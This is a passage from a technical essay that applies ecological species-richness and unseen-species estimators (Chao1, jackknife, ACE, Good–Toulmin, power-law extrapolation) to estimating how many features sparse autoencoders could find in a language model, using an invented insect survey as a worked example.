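Whether this happens in practice depends on how much an SAE gains from covering a real feature manifold more finely. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* includes experiments on artificial manifolds. For points on a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as the number of latents increased from 4 to 8 to 24. For some higher-dimensional hollow spheres, the loss kept falling without a plateau up to at least 10,000 latents, and β was roughly 0.05 for spheres of 6 to 8 dimensions.

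When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be present more or less strongly, the loss instead levelled off at about two latents per dimension. The SAE used one latent for the positive direction of each axis and one for the negative. The paper describes this geometry as more realistic and the early plateau as probably the strongest argument against runaway allocation to manifolds.

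Even so, it leaves the question open, because nobody knows α or the shapes of real features. Measured firing frequencies give some evidence about α, but splitting and combination distort them. More speculatively, if the scaling laws of language models reflect the frequencies of their features, α would be between 0.07 and 0.34. That range is above the β of the hollow spheres, though only slightly at its lower end.

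More recent evidence from a real model is less reassuring than the artificial plateau. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, located manifolds for concepts such as years, colours, temperatures and days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained SAEs of five designs and measured how well a limited number of latents could reconstruct each manifold. Accuracy kept improving as the number of latents rose well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. On the manifold for years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade.

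So real SAEs seem to use more latents on a manifold than they need. But β describes how many more they would use in a larger dictionary. An SAE could use 20 latents on a manifold instead of 4 and add no more as the dictionary grows, which would hardly affect the discovery curve.

The way the loss falls as dictionaries grow does not settle the matter, because the model predicts that the loss falls as N^−α when α is smaller and as N^−β when β is smaller. The measured exponent is therefore the smaller of the two, but it doesn't show which one that is. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted such exponents to the reconstruction error of 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Five sixths of the way through the models, the exponent was within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that OpenAI researchers had measured for GPT-4 at the same relative depth.

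An exponent of 0.15, for example, is compatible with very different discovery curves:

- If α is 0.15 and β is larger, ten times as many latents find ten times as many features.
- If β is 0.15 and α is 0.5, they find 5.8 times as many.
- If β is 0.15 and α is 1, they find 3.8 times as many.

Zaher and colleagues also found that the exponent varied between layers and that the curvature of a layer's activations predicted it well, accounting for 93% of the variation in the larger model. This could mean that β sets the exponent, since β depends on the shape of features and α only on their frequency. But the inference is weak, because Zaher and colleagues attribute much of curvature's influence to a floor below which the error doesn't fall, and the allocation model has no such floor. The SAEs also differed in how much training they had received.

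The frequency thresholds from Sonnet are ambiguous in the same way. The model predicts that the frequency of the rarest feature found falls as N^−(1+min(α, β)). The observed threshold fell roughly as one over the number of live latents, which suggests that the smaller of α and β is close to zero. If it were 0.5, the threshold would have fallen about 39-fold between the smallest and largest dictionary instead of about 11-fold. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, as in the worked example, it would have fallen about 15-fold, and word counts are probably too crude a measure of feature frequency to distinguish 15 from 11. The number of features found could therefore be growing in proportion to dictionary size or more slowly.

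### Why a larger dictionary is not a larger sample

When ecologists set twice as many traps in a forest, they catch more individuals from the same community, and chance plays a large part in which species they catch. Their estimates depend on repeat sightings, which a larger dictionary doesn't provide.

In the discrete version of the allocation model, an SAE with a million latents finds a million features, each exactly once, whether it is trained on a network with 2 million features or one with 2 billion. The results therefore can't be used to tell the two networks apart. The discovery curve is a straight line until it reaches the total number of features, so there is no earlier bend from which to extrapolate.

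With manifolds, some features get several latents, but the number depends on the feature's frequency and shape, and two latents for the same manifold are not equivalent to two catches of the same species. When β is below α, the discovery curve also bends, because an increasing share of latents goes to features already found. An ecologist might take this bend as a sign that the survey is nearing completion, but the model's list of features never ends.

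Comparing dictionaries of different sizes does not solve the problem. A concept with a latent only in the largest of the three Sonnet dictionaries was probably too rare to get one at the smaller sizes, and training the smaller SAEs again would in most cases leave it out again. Its absence is mostly not due to chance, so the three dictionaries can't be treated like three surveys of the same forest, in which a species may be missed by bad luck. Common concepts would appear in all three dictionaries because they are common enough to get a latent at every size. The overlap between dictionaries would therefore reflect the sizes that Templeton and colleagues chose, and different sizes would give a different overlap for the same network.

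Feature splitting distorts the counts further. If the comparison links all eleven San Francisco latents in the largest dictionary to the original latent, they count as one feature seen repeatedly. If it links none of them, they count as up to eleven new features, each seen once, which inflates the estimate of how many features are still missing.

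## Species-richness estimators and the data they need

Species-richness estimators rely mainly on the species that a survey found only once or twice, since almost any survey would find the common ones. The example for every estimator will be the invented insect survey in the table, which has 5,000 records of 1,000 species.

| Records per species | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Over 10 |
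|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of species | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 75 | 60 | 45 | 50 |

The 200 species with one record are called singletons, and the 100 with two are called doubletons. In the formulas, S is the number of species seen, n is the number of records, and fₖ is the number of species with exactly k records. Here f₁ is 200 and f₂ is 100. The number of unseen species, f₀, is unknown.

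### Individuals or presences

Ecologists work with two kinds of data, abundance and incidence (Gotelli, Chao and Colwell, 2024, *Measuring and Estimating Species Richness, Taxonomic and Phylogenetic Diversity*). In abundance data, each record is one individual, which belongs to exactly one species. In incidence data, each record lists the species present in one trap or plot, but not how many individuals there were.

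Incidence data are often easier to collect. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) points out that microbes and clonal plants have no clear individuals, and that counting a flock or herd may be impractical.

Features need the incidence form because a single token can activate hundreds of them, whereas an insect belongs to only one species. A token is therefore more like a trap than an insect. Counting each activation as a separate individual would also treat the features on one token as independent draws, although features for San Francisco and California, for example, probably often occur together. Neighbouring tokens also tend to share a subject, so whole documents may be better sampling units than tokens.

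The 5,000 records in the invented survey can be abundance data, where each record is one insect, or incidence data, where each record is one species found in one trap. The incidence data could come from 500 traps with an average of ten species in each.

### Two samples

The Lincoln–Petersen method estimates the size of an animal population from two catches. Researchers mark the n₁ animals in the first catch and release them, then count the marked animals, m, among the n₂ in the second. If the second catch is a fair sample, the marked share of it, m/n₂, should be close to the marked share of the whole population, n₁/N. This gives the estimate

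N = n₁n₂/m.

The method also works for lists of species. Suppose two teams each handled half of the 500 traps, each found 850 species, and 700 species were on both lists. Together they would have found 1,000 species. The estimated total is 850 × 850 / 700, or about 1,032, so about 32 species would be missing from both lists.

This estimate is too low if some species are easier to catch than others. The first team's list then consists largely of easy species, which the second team also tends to find, so the overlap m is larger than it would be if all species were equally easy to catch. Two lists also omit most of the detail in the data, because a species on both may have been recorded twice or fifty times.

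### Sample coverage

Sample coverage is the share of all individuals in the community that belong to species already seen. Alan Turing devised the standard estimate during his codebreaking work in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953). According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025), Good later forgot Turing's simple justification for the estimate.

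One way to justify it is to imagine the 5,000 records in random order. The last record is the first sighting of its species only if that species has no other record, which makes it a singleton. Since 200 of the 5,000 records belong to singletons, the chance that the last one was new is 200/5,000, or 4%. The next record should have about the same chance, so the estimated coverage is

C = 1 − f₁/n = 96%.

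This estimate requires no assumption about how common the species are, and it is fairly precise. One of the formulas that Chang and colleagues compare gives a 95% confidence interval of 95.2% to 96.8% for the invented survey. Lee and Böhme (2024) used a genetic algorithm to search for better estimators in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, and the ones they found still had about 80% of the mean squared error of Turing's.

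For incidence data, coverage is the share of all occurrences that belongs to species already found. By the same reasoning, the expected number of new species in one more trap is the number of singletons divided by the number of traps, which is 200/500, or 0.4, in the example. This agrees with the coverage estimate, since a trap contains ten species on average and each has a 4% chance of being new.

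A survey with 96% coverage can have found far fewer than 96% of the species, because the missing species tend to be rarer than those already seen. If 200 species are missing, as the next estimator suggests, the survey has found 1,000 of 1,200, or 83%. The missing species together account for 4% of individuals, an average of 0.02% each, compared with 0.096% each for the species already seen. That same 4% could also be spread across 20,000 missing species, at an average of 0.0002% each.

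### Chao1 and its lower bound

Getting from coverage to a number of species therefore requires an estimate of how common the unseen species are. Singletons are the closest guide. By Turing's method, the average singleton makes up a share 2f₂/(nf₁) of all individuals, which is one in 5,000 here. If unseen species are equally common, it takes 200 of them to make up the missing 4%. If they are rarer, it takes more. Dividing f₁/n by 2f₂/(nf₁) gives f₁²/(2f₂), and adding this to the species already seen gives the Chao1 estimator:

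Chao1 = S + f₁²/(2f₂) = 1,000 + 200²/200 = 1,200.

Anne Chao derived the formula in 1984 from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which makes it clear why the result is a lower bound:

1. Suppose species i makes up a share pᵢ of all individuals. The probability that it has no records among n is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding up such probabilities over all species gives the expected numbers of unseen species, singletons and doubletons:
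   - E(f₀) = Σ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ
   - E(f₁) = n Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹
   - E(f₂) = ½n(n − 1) Σ pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻²
2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality holds for any two lists of numbers aᵢ and bᵢ: (Σ aᵢbᵢ)² ≤ (Σ aᵢ²)(Σ bᵢ²).
3. Let aᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)^(n/2) and bᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n/2 − 1). The left side becomes (E(f₁)/n)², and the right side becomes E(f₀) × 2E(f₂)/(n(n − 1)).
4. Solving for the number of unseen species gives E(f₀) ≥ ((n − 1)/n) × E(f₁)²/(2E(f₂)).

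Chao1 replaces the expected counts with the observed ones and omits the factor (n − 1)/n, which is almost exactly 1 for 5,000 records.

The two sides are equal only if all species are equally common, which never happens in nature. But common species add almost nothing to any of the three sums, so the two sides are nearly equal if the rare species are about equally common. Suppose a community has 544 rare species, each expected to be recorded once. By chance, about 200 of them will have no records, 200 will have one and 100 will have two. Chao1 then estimates the number of unseen species correctly, however much the common species differ in abundance.

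Suppose instead that the community contains 10,000 rare species, each with a 1% chance of appearing in the survey. They add about 99 singletons and less than one doubleton, and about 9,900 of them remain unseen. The other singletons and doubletons could come from about 370 more common species with two expected records each, and about 51 of those species remain unseen. The survey again has 200 singletons and 100 doubletons, and Chao1 is again 1,200, but the true total is about 10,950. The coverage estimate is 96% in both communities, which is correct for both.

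So these counts cannot rule out a huge number of very rare species. *On the Estimation of the Number of Classes in a Population* (Goodman, 1949) had already shown that no unbiased estimate exists without some prior knowledge of the population.

The usual 95% confidence interval for Chao1 in the invented survey runs from 1,139 to 1,288. It accounts for chance variation in the counts but not for the gap between the lower bound and the true richness.

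### Chao2

The incidence version, Chao2, comes from Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture—Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*. The derivation is the same, with the number of sampling units T in place of n, and the probability of finding species i in one unit in place of pᵢ. Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of species found in exactly one and exactly two units:

Chao2 = S + ((T − 1)/T) × Q₁²/(2Q₂).

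With 500 traps, the factor (T − 1)/T barely changes the estimate, which is 1,199.6. If the same Q₁ and Q₂ came from ten traps, the estimate would be 1,180.

With only two samples, the factor is one half. The two teams' lists share 700 species, and another 300 appear on only one list, so Chao2 gives 1,000 + ½ × 300²/1,400, or 1,032. The Lincoln–Petersen formula gives the same estimate, as it always does when the two lists are equally long. Combining the 500 traps into two samples lowers the estimate of unseen species from 200 to 32 for the same insects. The 700 species found by both teams include many common ones, which makes the rare species look easier to find than they are.

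### The jackknife and ACE

The jackknife is a general method for reducing bias by seeing how an estimate changes when part of the data is left out. Burnham and Overton (1979), in *Robust Estimation of Population Size When Capture Probabilities Vary Among Animals*, used it to estimate the size of animal populations. For species, leaving out one record lowers the count by one if the record is a singleton and otherwise has no effect, so the average loss is f₁/n. The first-order jackknife multiplies this loss by n − 1 and adds it to the count:

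Jackknife = S + f₁(n − 1)/n ≈ S + f₁ = 1,200.

The jackknife matches Chao1 here only because there are twice as many singletons as doubletons. With 50 doubletons, Chao1 would be 1,400 and the jackknife still 1,200. The jackknife also can't exceed twice the number of species seen, however many are missing, because there can't be more singletons than species seen. A second-order version, roughly S + 2f₁ − f₂, gives 1,300 with the original counts.

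Gotelli and colleagues argue that the jackknife has no theoretical basis for estimating species richness, because it requires the bias to shrink with sample size in a way that species counts don't follow. *A more reliable species richness estimator based on the Gamma–Poisson model* (Chiu, 2023) simulates a very uneven community of 1,000 species. The first-order jackknife estimate averaged 629 with 1,000 records, 1,040 with 4,000 and 1,081 with 8,000, so the overestimate grew when the number of records doubled from 4,000 to 8,000.

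The abundance-based coverage estimator (ACE) uses more of the data. It usually treats species with up to ten records as rare and works in three steps:

1. Set aside the species with more than ten records, 50 in the example, since similar species are unlikely to be missing.
2. Estimate the coverage of the rare group. It has 950 species and 4,300 records, so its coverage is 1 − 200/4,300, or 95.3%. Dividing 950 by this gives 996 rare species, which would be about right if they were all equally common.
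3. Add a correction for unevenness, f₁γ²/C, where C is the coverage of the rare group and γ² is an estimate of how much its species differ in frequency. Here γ² is about 0.23, which adds 47 species.

ACE gives a total of about 1,094 species, which is lower than the Chao1 estimate even though Chao1 estimates a lower bound. Most species in this survey's "rare" group have several records, so the group's average coverage and unevenness give little information about the species with one record or none. The incidence version of ACE is ICE.

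### Rarefaction

Rarefaction makes surveys of different sizes comparable by working out how many species the larger one would contain if it had fewer records. It doesn't estimate unseen species. In an example from Gotelli and colleagues, beetle traps caught 243 beetles of 31 species in young pine plantations but only 63 beetles of nine species in old ones. A fair comparison sets those nine species against the average number found in random samples of 63 beetles from the young plantations.

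There is no need to draw such selections, because the average has an exact formula. If species i has Xᵢ records, the expected number of species among m records chosen at random from n is

S(m) = S − Σ C(n − Xᵢ, m)/C(n, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and each term in the sum is the probability that the selection misses a species. Half of the invented survey would miss about half of the singletons, a quarter of the doubletons, an eighth of the species with three records, and so on. The expected count is 851, close to the 850 species on each team's list.

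Calculating this for every m gives a smooth accumulation curve. Its slope at any point is the chance that the next record is a new species, which equals one minus the coverage. *Interpolating, Extrapolating, and Comparing Incidence-Based Species Accumulation Curves* (Colwell, Mao and Chang, 2004) develops the corresponding model for incidence data, in which m counts traps or plots.

Surveys of equal size may still differ in completeness, because a sample large enough to capture nearly all the species in a community with few species may miss most of those in a rich one. Ecologists therefore also compare surveys at equal coverage. Either way, they compare the numbers of species found under similar conditions, not the total numbers of species.

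### What the estimators assume

All these methods share several assumptions, and for most of these assumptions we can say whether a violation makes the estimate too high or too low.

- The population is closed. Fewster (2015) defines this as no births, deaths, immigration or emigration during the study. For species, it means that the list stays the same. If species come and go, there are fewer repeat sightings, and the estimate is too high for any single moment. A trained network whose weights no longer change meets this condition better than a forest does.
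- The samples are independent. If neighbouring traps tend to catch the same species, a species is likely to turn up in several traps or in none. This leaves too few singletons, so the estimate is too low. Samples chosen to be as different as possible have the opposite effect.
- Every record has the right species name. Suppose an ecologist mistakes 20 insects from common species for 20 new species. The survey then has 1,020 species and 220 singletons, and Chao1 rises from 1,200 to 1,262. An error in 0.4% of records has added 62 species, 42 of which nobody claims to have seen. If the ecologist instead assigns 20 real singletons to common species, Chao1 falls to 1,142.
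- Every species can be caught. Species that never enter the traps leave no trace in the counts, so the estimate leaves them out entirely. For a network, this applies to any feature that never occurs in the chosen corpus.

The standard formulas also assume that the survey either could sample the same place twice or covers only a small part of the area. Chao and Colwell give a correction for surveys that cover a large part of the area without repetition. If the 500 traps covered half of all possible trap sites, the corrected estimate would be about 1,100 instead of 1,200.

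Incidence models usually also assume that species occur in a trap independently of one another. Di Biase, Fattorini and Marcelli (2025), in *A design-based view of species richness estimation in environmental surveys*, call this unrealistic because species share habitats or avoid one another. They show that the formulas for Chao2, ICE and the jackknife don't need this assumption as long as the plots are independent, although the usual formulas for the estimators' margins of error do. This matters for features because many of them probably occur together.

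### How far the estimates fall short

The estimators sometimes work well. Gotelli and colleagues describe 20,225 ant records from New England that include 127 species, from which Chao1 gives an estimate of about 135. Separately, ecologists had identified eight more species in neighbouring New York and Quebec that probably live in New England too, which would also bring the total to 135. But the survey was unusually thorough, with an average of 159 records per species.

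Di Biase and colleagues tested the estimators on two forests where researchers had recorded every tree, so the true number of species was known. One was a 50-hectare area on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, with 221,758 trees of 302 species. They simulated 10,000 surveys using randomly placed circular plots with a 10-metre radius. The table shows the average error for the Panamanian forest.

| Method | 10 plots | 20 plots | 50 plots |
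|---|---|---|---|
| Species seen, no correction | −54% | −43% | −31% |
| Chao2 | −39% | −30% | −21% |
| First-order jackknife | −39% | −29% | −19% |
| Second-order jackknife | −32% | −23% | −14% |
| ICE | −38% | −31% | −22% |

With 50 plots, even the best of these methods missed 14% of the species, and Di Biase and colleagues consider 50 plots more work than is practical in most real surveys. The 95% confidence intervals for Chao2 contained the true number of species in only 2% of surveys with 10 plots and 16% with 50. In the other forest, in Massachusetts, Chao2 was still 17% too low with 50 plots, even though the forest had only 55 species.

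The bias comes largely from unevenness in how common the species are. In Chiu's simulations, each community had 1,000 species and each survey had 1,000 records. When all species were equally common, Chao1 averaged 1,006. In the four most uneven of the seven communities, it averaged between 755 and 809. Chao1's error shrank steadily as the number of records grew, unlike the jackknife's.

Even in the most uneven of these communities, the rarest species made up about one individual in 5,300. Many features in a language model probably occur less than once in a million tokens, so Chao1 could miss a much larger share of the features than of the species.

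### Newer estimators

Several newer methods try to reduce the bias by also using the numbers of species with three or four records. If there are more of these than an even community would produce, the rare species probably differ in frequency, and more of them must be missing. The results for the invented survey vary considerably:

- iChao2, an improved lower bound that uses the counts up to four, gives 1,237.
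- Chiu's estimator multiplies the unseen species in Chao1 by a factor between 1 and 1.5 that depends on f₃. Here it reaches the maximum and gives 1,300.
- An estimator by Lanumteang and Böhning uses the same three counts without a limit on the factor. It triples the unseen species and gives 1,600.

In Chiu's most uneven community, his estimator averaged 944 species from 1,000 records, while Chao1 averaged 786. His confidence intervals contained the true number 94% of the time, compared with 31% for Chao1, but his estimates varied almost twice as much between surveys. Removing more bias can make an estimator very unstable. For example, an estimator by Chao and Bunge, which assumes a particular mathematical form for the species' frequencies, averaged 6,701 in another community of 1,000 species. In the Panamanian forest, iChao2 was only slightly more accurate than Chao2 and underestimated the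 number of species by 19% with 50 plots.

Di Biase and colleagues had more success with an older coverage estimator, which Lee and Chao proposed in 1994. It is like ICE but doesn't set the common species aside. In the Panamanian forest, its error was −28% with 10 plots and −9% with 50.

Di Biase and colleagues reduced the error further by adding information from outside the random sample. Botanists often search deliberately for rare species where they expect to find them. The combined method counts the species found this way as present and applies the Lee–Chao formula only to the rest. In the Panamanian forest, this brought the error to between −2% and +5%. But the simulation assumed that the search had found the 91 species least likely to appear in a plot, which largely removes the hardest part of estimating richness.

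They also applied the method in the Maremma Regional Park in Italy, where 90 plots contained 608 plant species and botanists had listed 846. Together the two sources had 962 known species. All the standard estimators, using only the plot data, gave totals below 962. The combined method gave 1,390, with an interval from 966 to 1,814.

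## Extrapolating the curve and looking for an upper bound

Chao's formula gives a lower bound on how many species a survey has missed. Predicting how many new species a further sample would find is a different problem. Eriksson contrasts the two in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) as "how much could one discover?" and "how much will we discover?" The second question can be answered well as long as the further sample is not much larger than the original sample.

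### Predicting what a second sample adds

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times and so on. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, work out the answer with a formula that I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin published in 1956:

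118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75.

If the further sample is t times as large as the first, the Good–Toulmin formula predicts this many new species:

t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − t⁴ f₄ + …

The alternating signs look arbitrary, but they follow from a short calculation:

1. Suppose records of a species arrive at random at a constant rate, with λ expected in the first sample. The probability that the first sample misses the species and the second finds it is e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−tλ)).
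2. As a power series, 1 − e^(−tλ) equals tλ − t²λ²/2! + t³λ³/3! − …
3. After multiplication by e^(−λ), the k-th term contains e^(−λ)λᵏ/k!, which is the probability that the species has exactly k records in the first sample.
4. Adding up these probabilities over all species gives the expected value of fₖ, and the survey supplies the observed one.

None of these steps assumes anything about how common the species are. For the invented insect survey, with 5,000 records of 1,000 species, the formula predicts about 83 new species in another 2,500 records and about 130 in another 5,000. (This leaves out the 50 commonest species, whose positive and negative terms should roughly cancel.)

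The formula breaks down for a further sample twice as large as the first. The first ten terms, 400 − 400 + 800 − 1,600 + 3,040 and so on, add up to minus 27,200 species. The weight tᵏ doubles with every term, so small chance variations in the number of species with nine or ten records dominate the total.

Orlitsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a community of only two equally common species. If a survey records each species 50 times, no species remain to be found, but the formula gives about minus 2 quadrillion new species for t = 2. With 51 records of one and 49 of the other, it gives about plus 3 quadrillion. The formula is still right on average, but its estimate from a single survey can be far off.

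### Smoothing

Cutting the series off after a few terms does not solve this, because the last term can dominate the sum. But the error tends to change sign from one cut-off to the next, so averaging over several cut-offs removes much of it. This averaging amounts to multiplying the k-th term by the probability that a randomly chosen cut-off is at least k.

For the invented survey and t = 2, the cut-off that Orlitsky and colleagues recommend is the number of heads in five coin tosses. This changes the weights on f₁ to f₅ from 2, −4, 8, −16 and 32 to 1.94, −3.25, 4, −3 and 1, and makes all later weights zero. The prediction is 258 new species, which is at least plausible.

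Smoothing extends the range of prediction, but not very far. Orlitsky and colleagues prove that no estimator's worst-case error can approach zero unless t grows more slowly than the logarithm of the sample size. For a million records, the natural logarithm is about 14. Even within that range the guarantee can be weak, because it bounds the error relative to the number of further records, not the number of new species. For a first sample of a million records, their inequality limits the typical error to about 30,000 species when t is 2 and about 3 million when t is 10.

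Estimators usually do better on real data than in the worst case. The smoothed estimator accurately predicted the number of distinct words in *Hamlet* from a random fifth of the play's words, but its margins of error are less reliable. Eriksson drew 1,000 words at random with the frequencies they have in *Hamlet* and predicted how many new words the next 5,000 would contain. The smoothed estimator's 95% intervals included the true number only 15% of the time. Eriksson also designed a new estimator to minimise a bound on the worst-case error. Its intervals included the true number 95.5% of the time in the *Hamlet* test and 78% of the time for a community of 5,000 equally common species.

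Eriksson also covers samples that are sets of items that may depend on one another, which is the case that matters for features. If no set has more than B items, the worst-case error of the Good–Toulmin formula is up to B times larger. For example, if we have seen a million independent tokens with at most 100 active features each and want to predict the number of new features in a million more, the bound on the typical error is about 141,000 features. It would be about 1,400 if each token had one active feature. The worst case occurs when features always appear in the same groups of 100, so each token has either all of a group or none of it. Prediction intervals for sets whose items depend strongly on one another remain an open problem.

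### Shakespeare's vocabulary

In the classic application, *Estimating the number of unseen species*, Efron and Thisted (1976) asked how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. His known works contain 884,647 words, of which 31,534 are distinct, counting "girl" and "girls" separately. He used 14,376 of them once and 4,343 twice.

The Good–Toulmin formula predicts that another 884,647 words of Shakespeare would contain 11,430 distinct words that don't appear in his known works, with a standard error of 178. This assumes that the new text would resemble the old, and Efron and Thisted note that the assumption would fail if the new text consisted entirely of business letters.

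The unsmoothed series is useless for ten times as much new text. Smoothing over nine terms gives a prediction of about 45,200 with a standard error of 4,000. Smoothing over 19 terms gives about 53,900, but with a standard error of roughly 700,000. The nine-term series may have a large bias, so both standard errors are poor guides to the true uncertainty.

Efron and Thisted therefore used a computer instead to search for the smallest and largest numbers of new words compatible with the data, allowing each of the first nine counts to be off by about one standard deviation. The table compares these limits with Fisher's model, which assumes a particular mathematical form for the distribution of word frequencies.

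| New text, relative to known works | Fewest new words | Most new words | Fisher's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11,200 | 11,700 | 11,500 |
| 3 times | 23,800 | 29,400 | 26,600 |
| 5 times | 29,900 | 45,900 | 37,600 |
| 10 times | 34,600 | 86,600 | 57,700 |
| 20 times | 35,500 | 167,500 | 85,200 |
| Unlimited | 35,600 | No limit | No limit |

The lower limit hardly changes beyond ten times the original text, while the upper limit keeps rising. The well-known conclusion that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 more words than he used comes from this lower limit. Chao's formula gives a weaker lower bound of about 23,800 for the same data.

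Fisher's model fits the counts closely. It predicts 4,305 words used twice, 2,281 used three times and 1,471 used four times, and the actual numbers are 4,343, 2,292 and 1,463. But it also implies an infinite vocabulary, so Efron and Thisted knew it "must ultimately fail." They also found a distribution with five groups of word frequencies that reproduces the model's first nine counts and leaves 59,568 words unseen. A good fit to the observed counts therefore does not show whether the total is finite or how large it is.

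### What language models can name

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied the smoothed estimator to language models. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems and 3,000 times for 50 human diseases, which gave up to 600,000 theorem names and 150,000 disease names per model. They counted two names as the same theorem if both led to the same page on Wikipedia or one of two mathematical databases, and as the same disease if both had the same identifier in a medical catalogue. They then predicted how many new theorems and diseases would appear in 100 times as many answers. The table shows results for five of the nine models.

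| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Diseases named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o but has a lower estimated total, because fewer of its theorems were rare. To check the method, Li and colleagues hid part of the answers and predicted what that part contained. The predictions were accurate, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the rest.

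A factor of 100 is far beyond that, and far beyond the theoretical range, since the natural logarithm of 600,000 is about 13. Li and colleagues chose 100 because their estimates levelled off at around 80, but their formula levels off with any data. They used only the first 6, 8 or 10 counts, and when the number of counts is fixed, the weights approach constants as t grows. With eight counts, the weight on f₁ can never exceed 8, and it reaches 7.57 by t = 80.

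For the invented insect survey, the same formula's estimate of unseen species also levels off at very large t, but at a value that depends on how many counts are used: 680 with six, 805 with eight and 920 with ten. So the "estimated total" columns are better read as rough predictions of what a very long series of further answers would contain, and the levelling-off is not evidence that the models had little more to name.

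The totals also depend on what counts as an item and on the sampling settings. When Li and colleagues accepted lemmas, laws, formulas and similar items as well as theorems, the estimate for ChatGPT-4o doubled to 2,410. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more varied, also raised the estimates.

Even so, repeated answers suit the method much better than SAE latents do. Each answer is an independent draw from the same model with the same prompt, and the rare theorems it includes vary by chance, like the insects that enter a trap. External databases can be used to determine which names refer to the same thing. The medical catalogue also provides an upper bound, because it has only 11,872 human diseases. Latents from increasingly large dictionaries have none of these advantages.

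One can apply the Good–Toulmin formula to a single trained SAE by treating tokens as samples and counting how often each latent fires. For example, this could predict how many of the dead latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary would fire in another 10 million tokens. But the total would then be the number of latents that can fire, which cannot exceed the dictionary size. Adding more tokens would never reveal a feature that has no latent.

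### Curves with and without a ceiling

A simpler approach is to fit a curve to the number of species found so far and extend it. Three common choices, with n for the number of records, are:

- the negative exponential, S(n) = A(1 − e^(−cn));
- the Michaelis–Menten curve, which comes from enzyme chemistry, S(n) = An/(B + n);
- the power law, S(n) = cnᶻ.

The first two approach a ceiling A, but the power law has no ceiling. The table compares all three when each passes through 850 species at 2,500 records and 1,000 species at 5,000 records, as in the invented survey.

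| Records | Negative exponential | Michaelis–Menten | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 599 | 654 | 723 |
| 2,500 | 850 | 850 | 850 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,031 | 1,097 | 1,176 |
| 500,000 | 1,032 | 1,212 | 2,944 |
| Unlimited | 1,032 | 1,214 | No limit |

Fitting either of the first two curves assumes that a total exists, while fitting the third assumes that it doesn't. The data can help to choose between them. Rarefaction gives 655 species for 1,250 records, which favours Michaelis–Menten. But this is weak evidence about the total, because the community with about 10,950 species in the discussion of Chao1 could produce nearly the same survey, and Michaelis–Menten would put its total at about 1,214.

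For language, the usual choice is a power law. According to Zipf's law, the frequency of the i-th most common word is roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α close to 1. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) proves that, under broad conditions, the number of distinct words in a text of n words grows as n^(1/α) if α is above 1. The number of words with a frequency above 1/n grows at the same rate.

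If features had frequencies proportional to i^(−1.1), ten times as many tokens would therefore reveal 10^(1/1.1) ≈ 8.1 times as many features. A hundred times as many tokens would reveal about 66 times as many features, and the number would grow without limit. Real text follows the rule only roughly. Dębowski notes that in texts of about a million words, α is typically near 1 but the vocabulary grows with an exponent of about 0.8, so ten times as much text contains about 6.3 times as many distinct words.

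A power law also allows predictions much further ahead. *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (Favaro and Naulet, 2021) develops an estimator for this case, and Eriksson shows that a simpler one has at least as good a guarantee. The simpler estimator sets the growth exponent to f₁/S, the share of species with only one record, and predicts S((1 + t)^(f₁/S) − 1) new species. For Shakespeare the exponent is 0.456, so the estimator predicts 11,700 new words for an equal amount of new text, close to the Good–Toulmin figure, and 62,600 for ten times as much. It cannot give a total, because it assumes that the number of species has no limit.

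### How often latents fire

The nearest available evidence on whether features follow such a law is how often latents fire. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this in three SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 latents. When they ranked the latents from most to least frequent, the middle of each ranking followed an approximate power law with α between 1.00 and 1.20. Frequencies fell much more steeply in the tail.

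The estimated total depends heavily on whether this drop reflects the network. If 100 features are active on an average token and feature frequencies follow a power law with α = 1.1 indefinitely, features beyond rank 100 million account for about 18 of the 100. If the drop is real, almost none of these features exist, and the total could be close to the number already found.

The sample size explains at most part of the drop. Peter and Søgaard used 100,000 tokens, so they could not measure frequencies much below one in 100,000. But if a power law with α = 1 held across their entire largest dictionary, even its rarest latent would fire roughly 30 times in the sample, so a shortfall should be visible.

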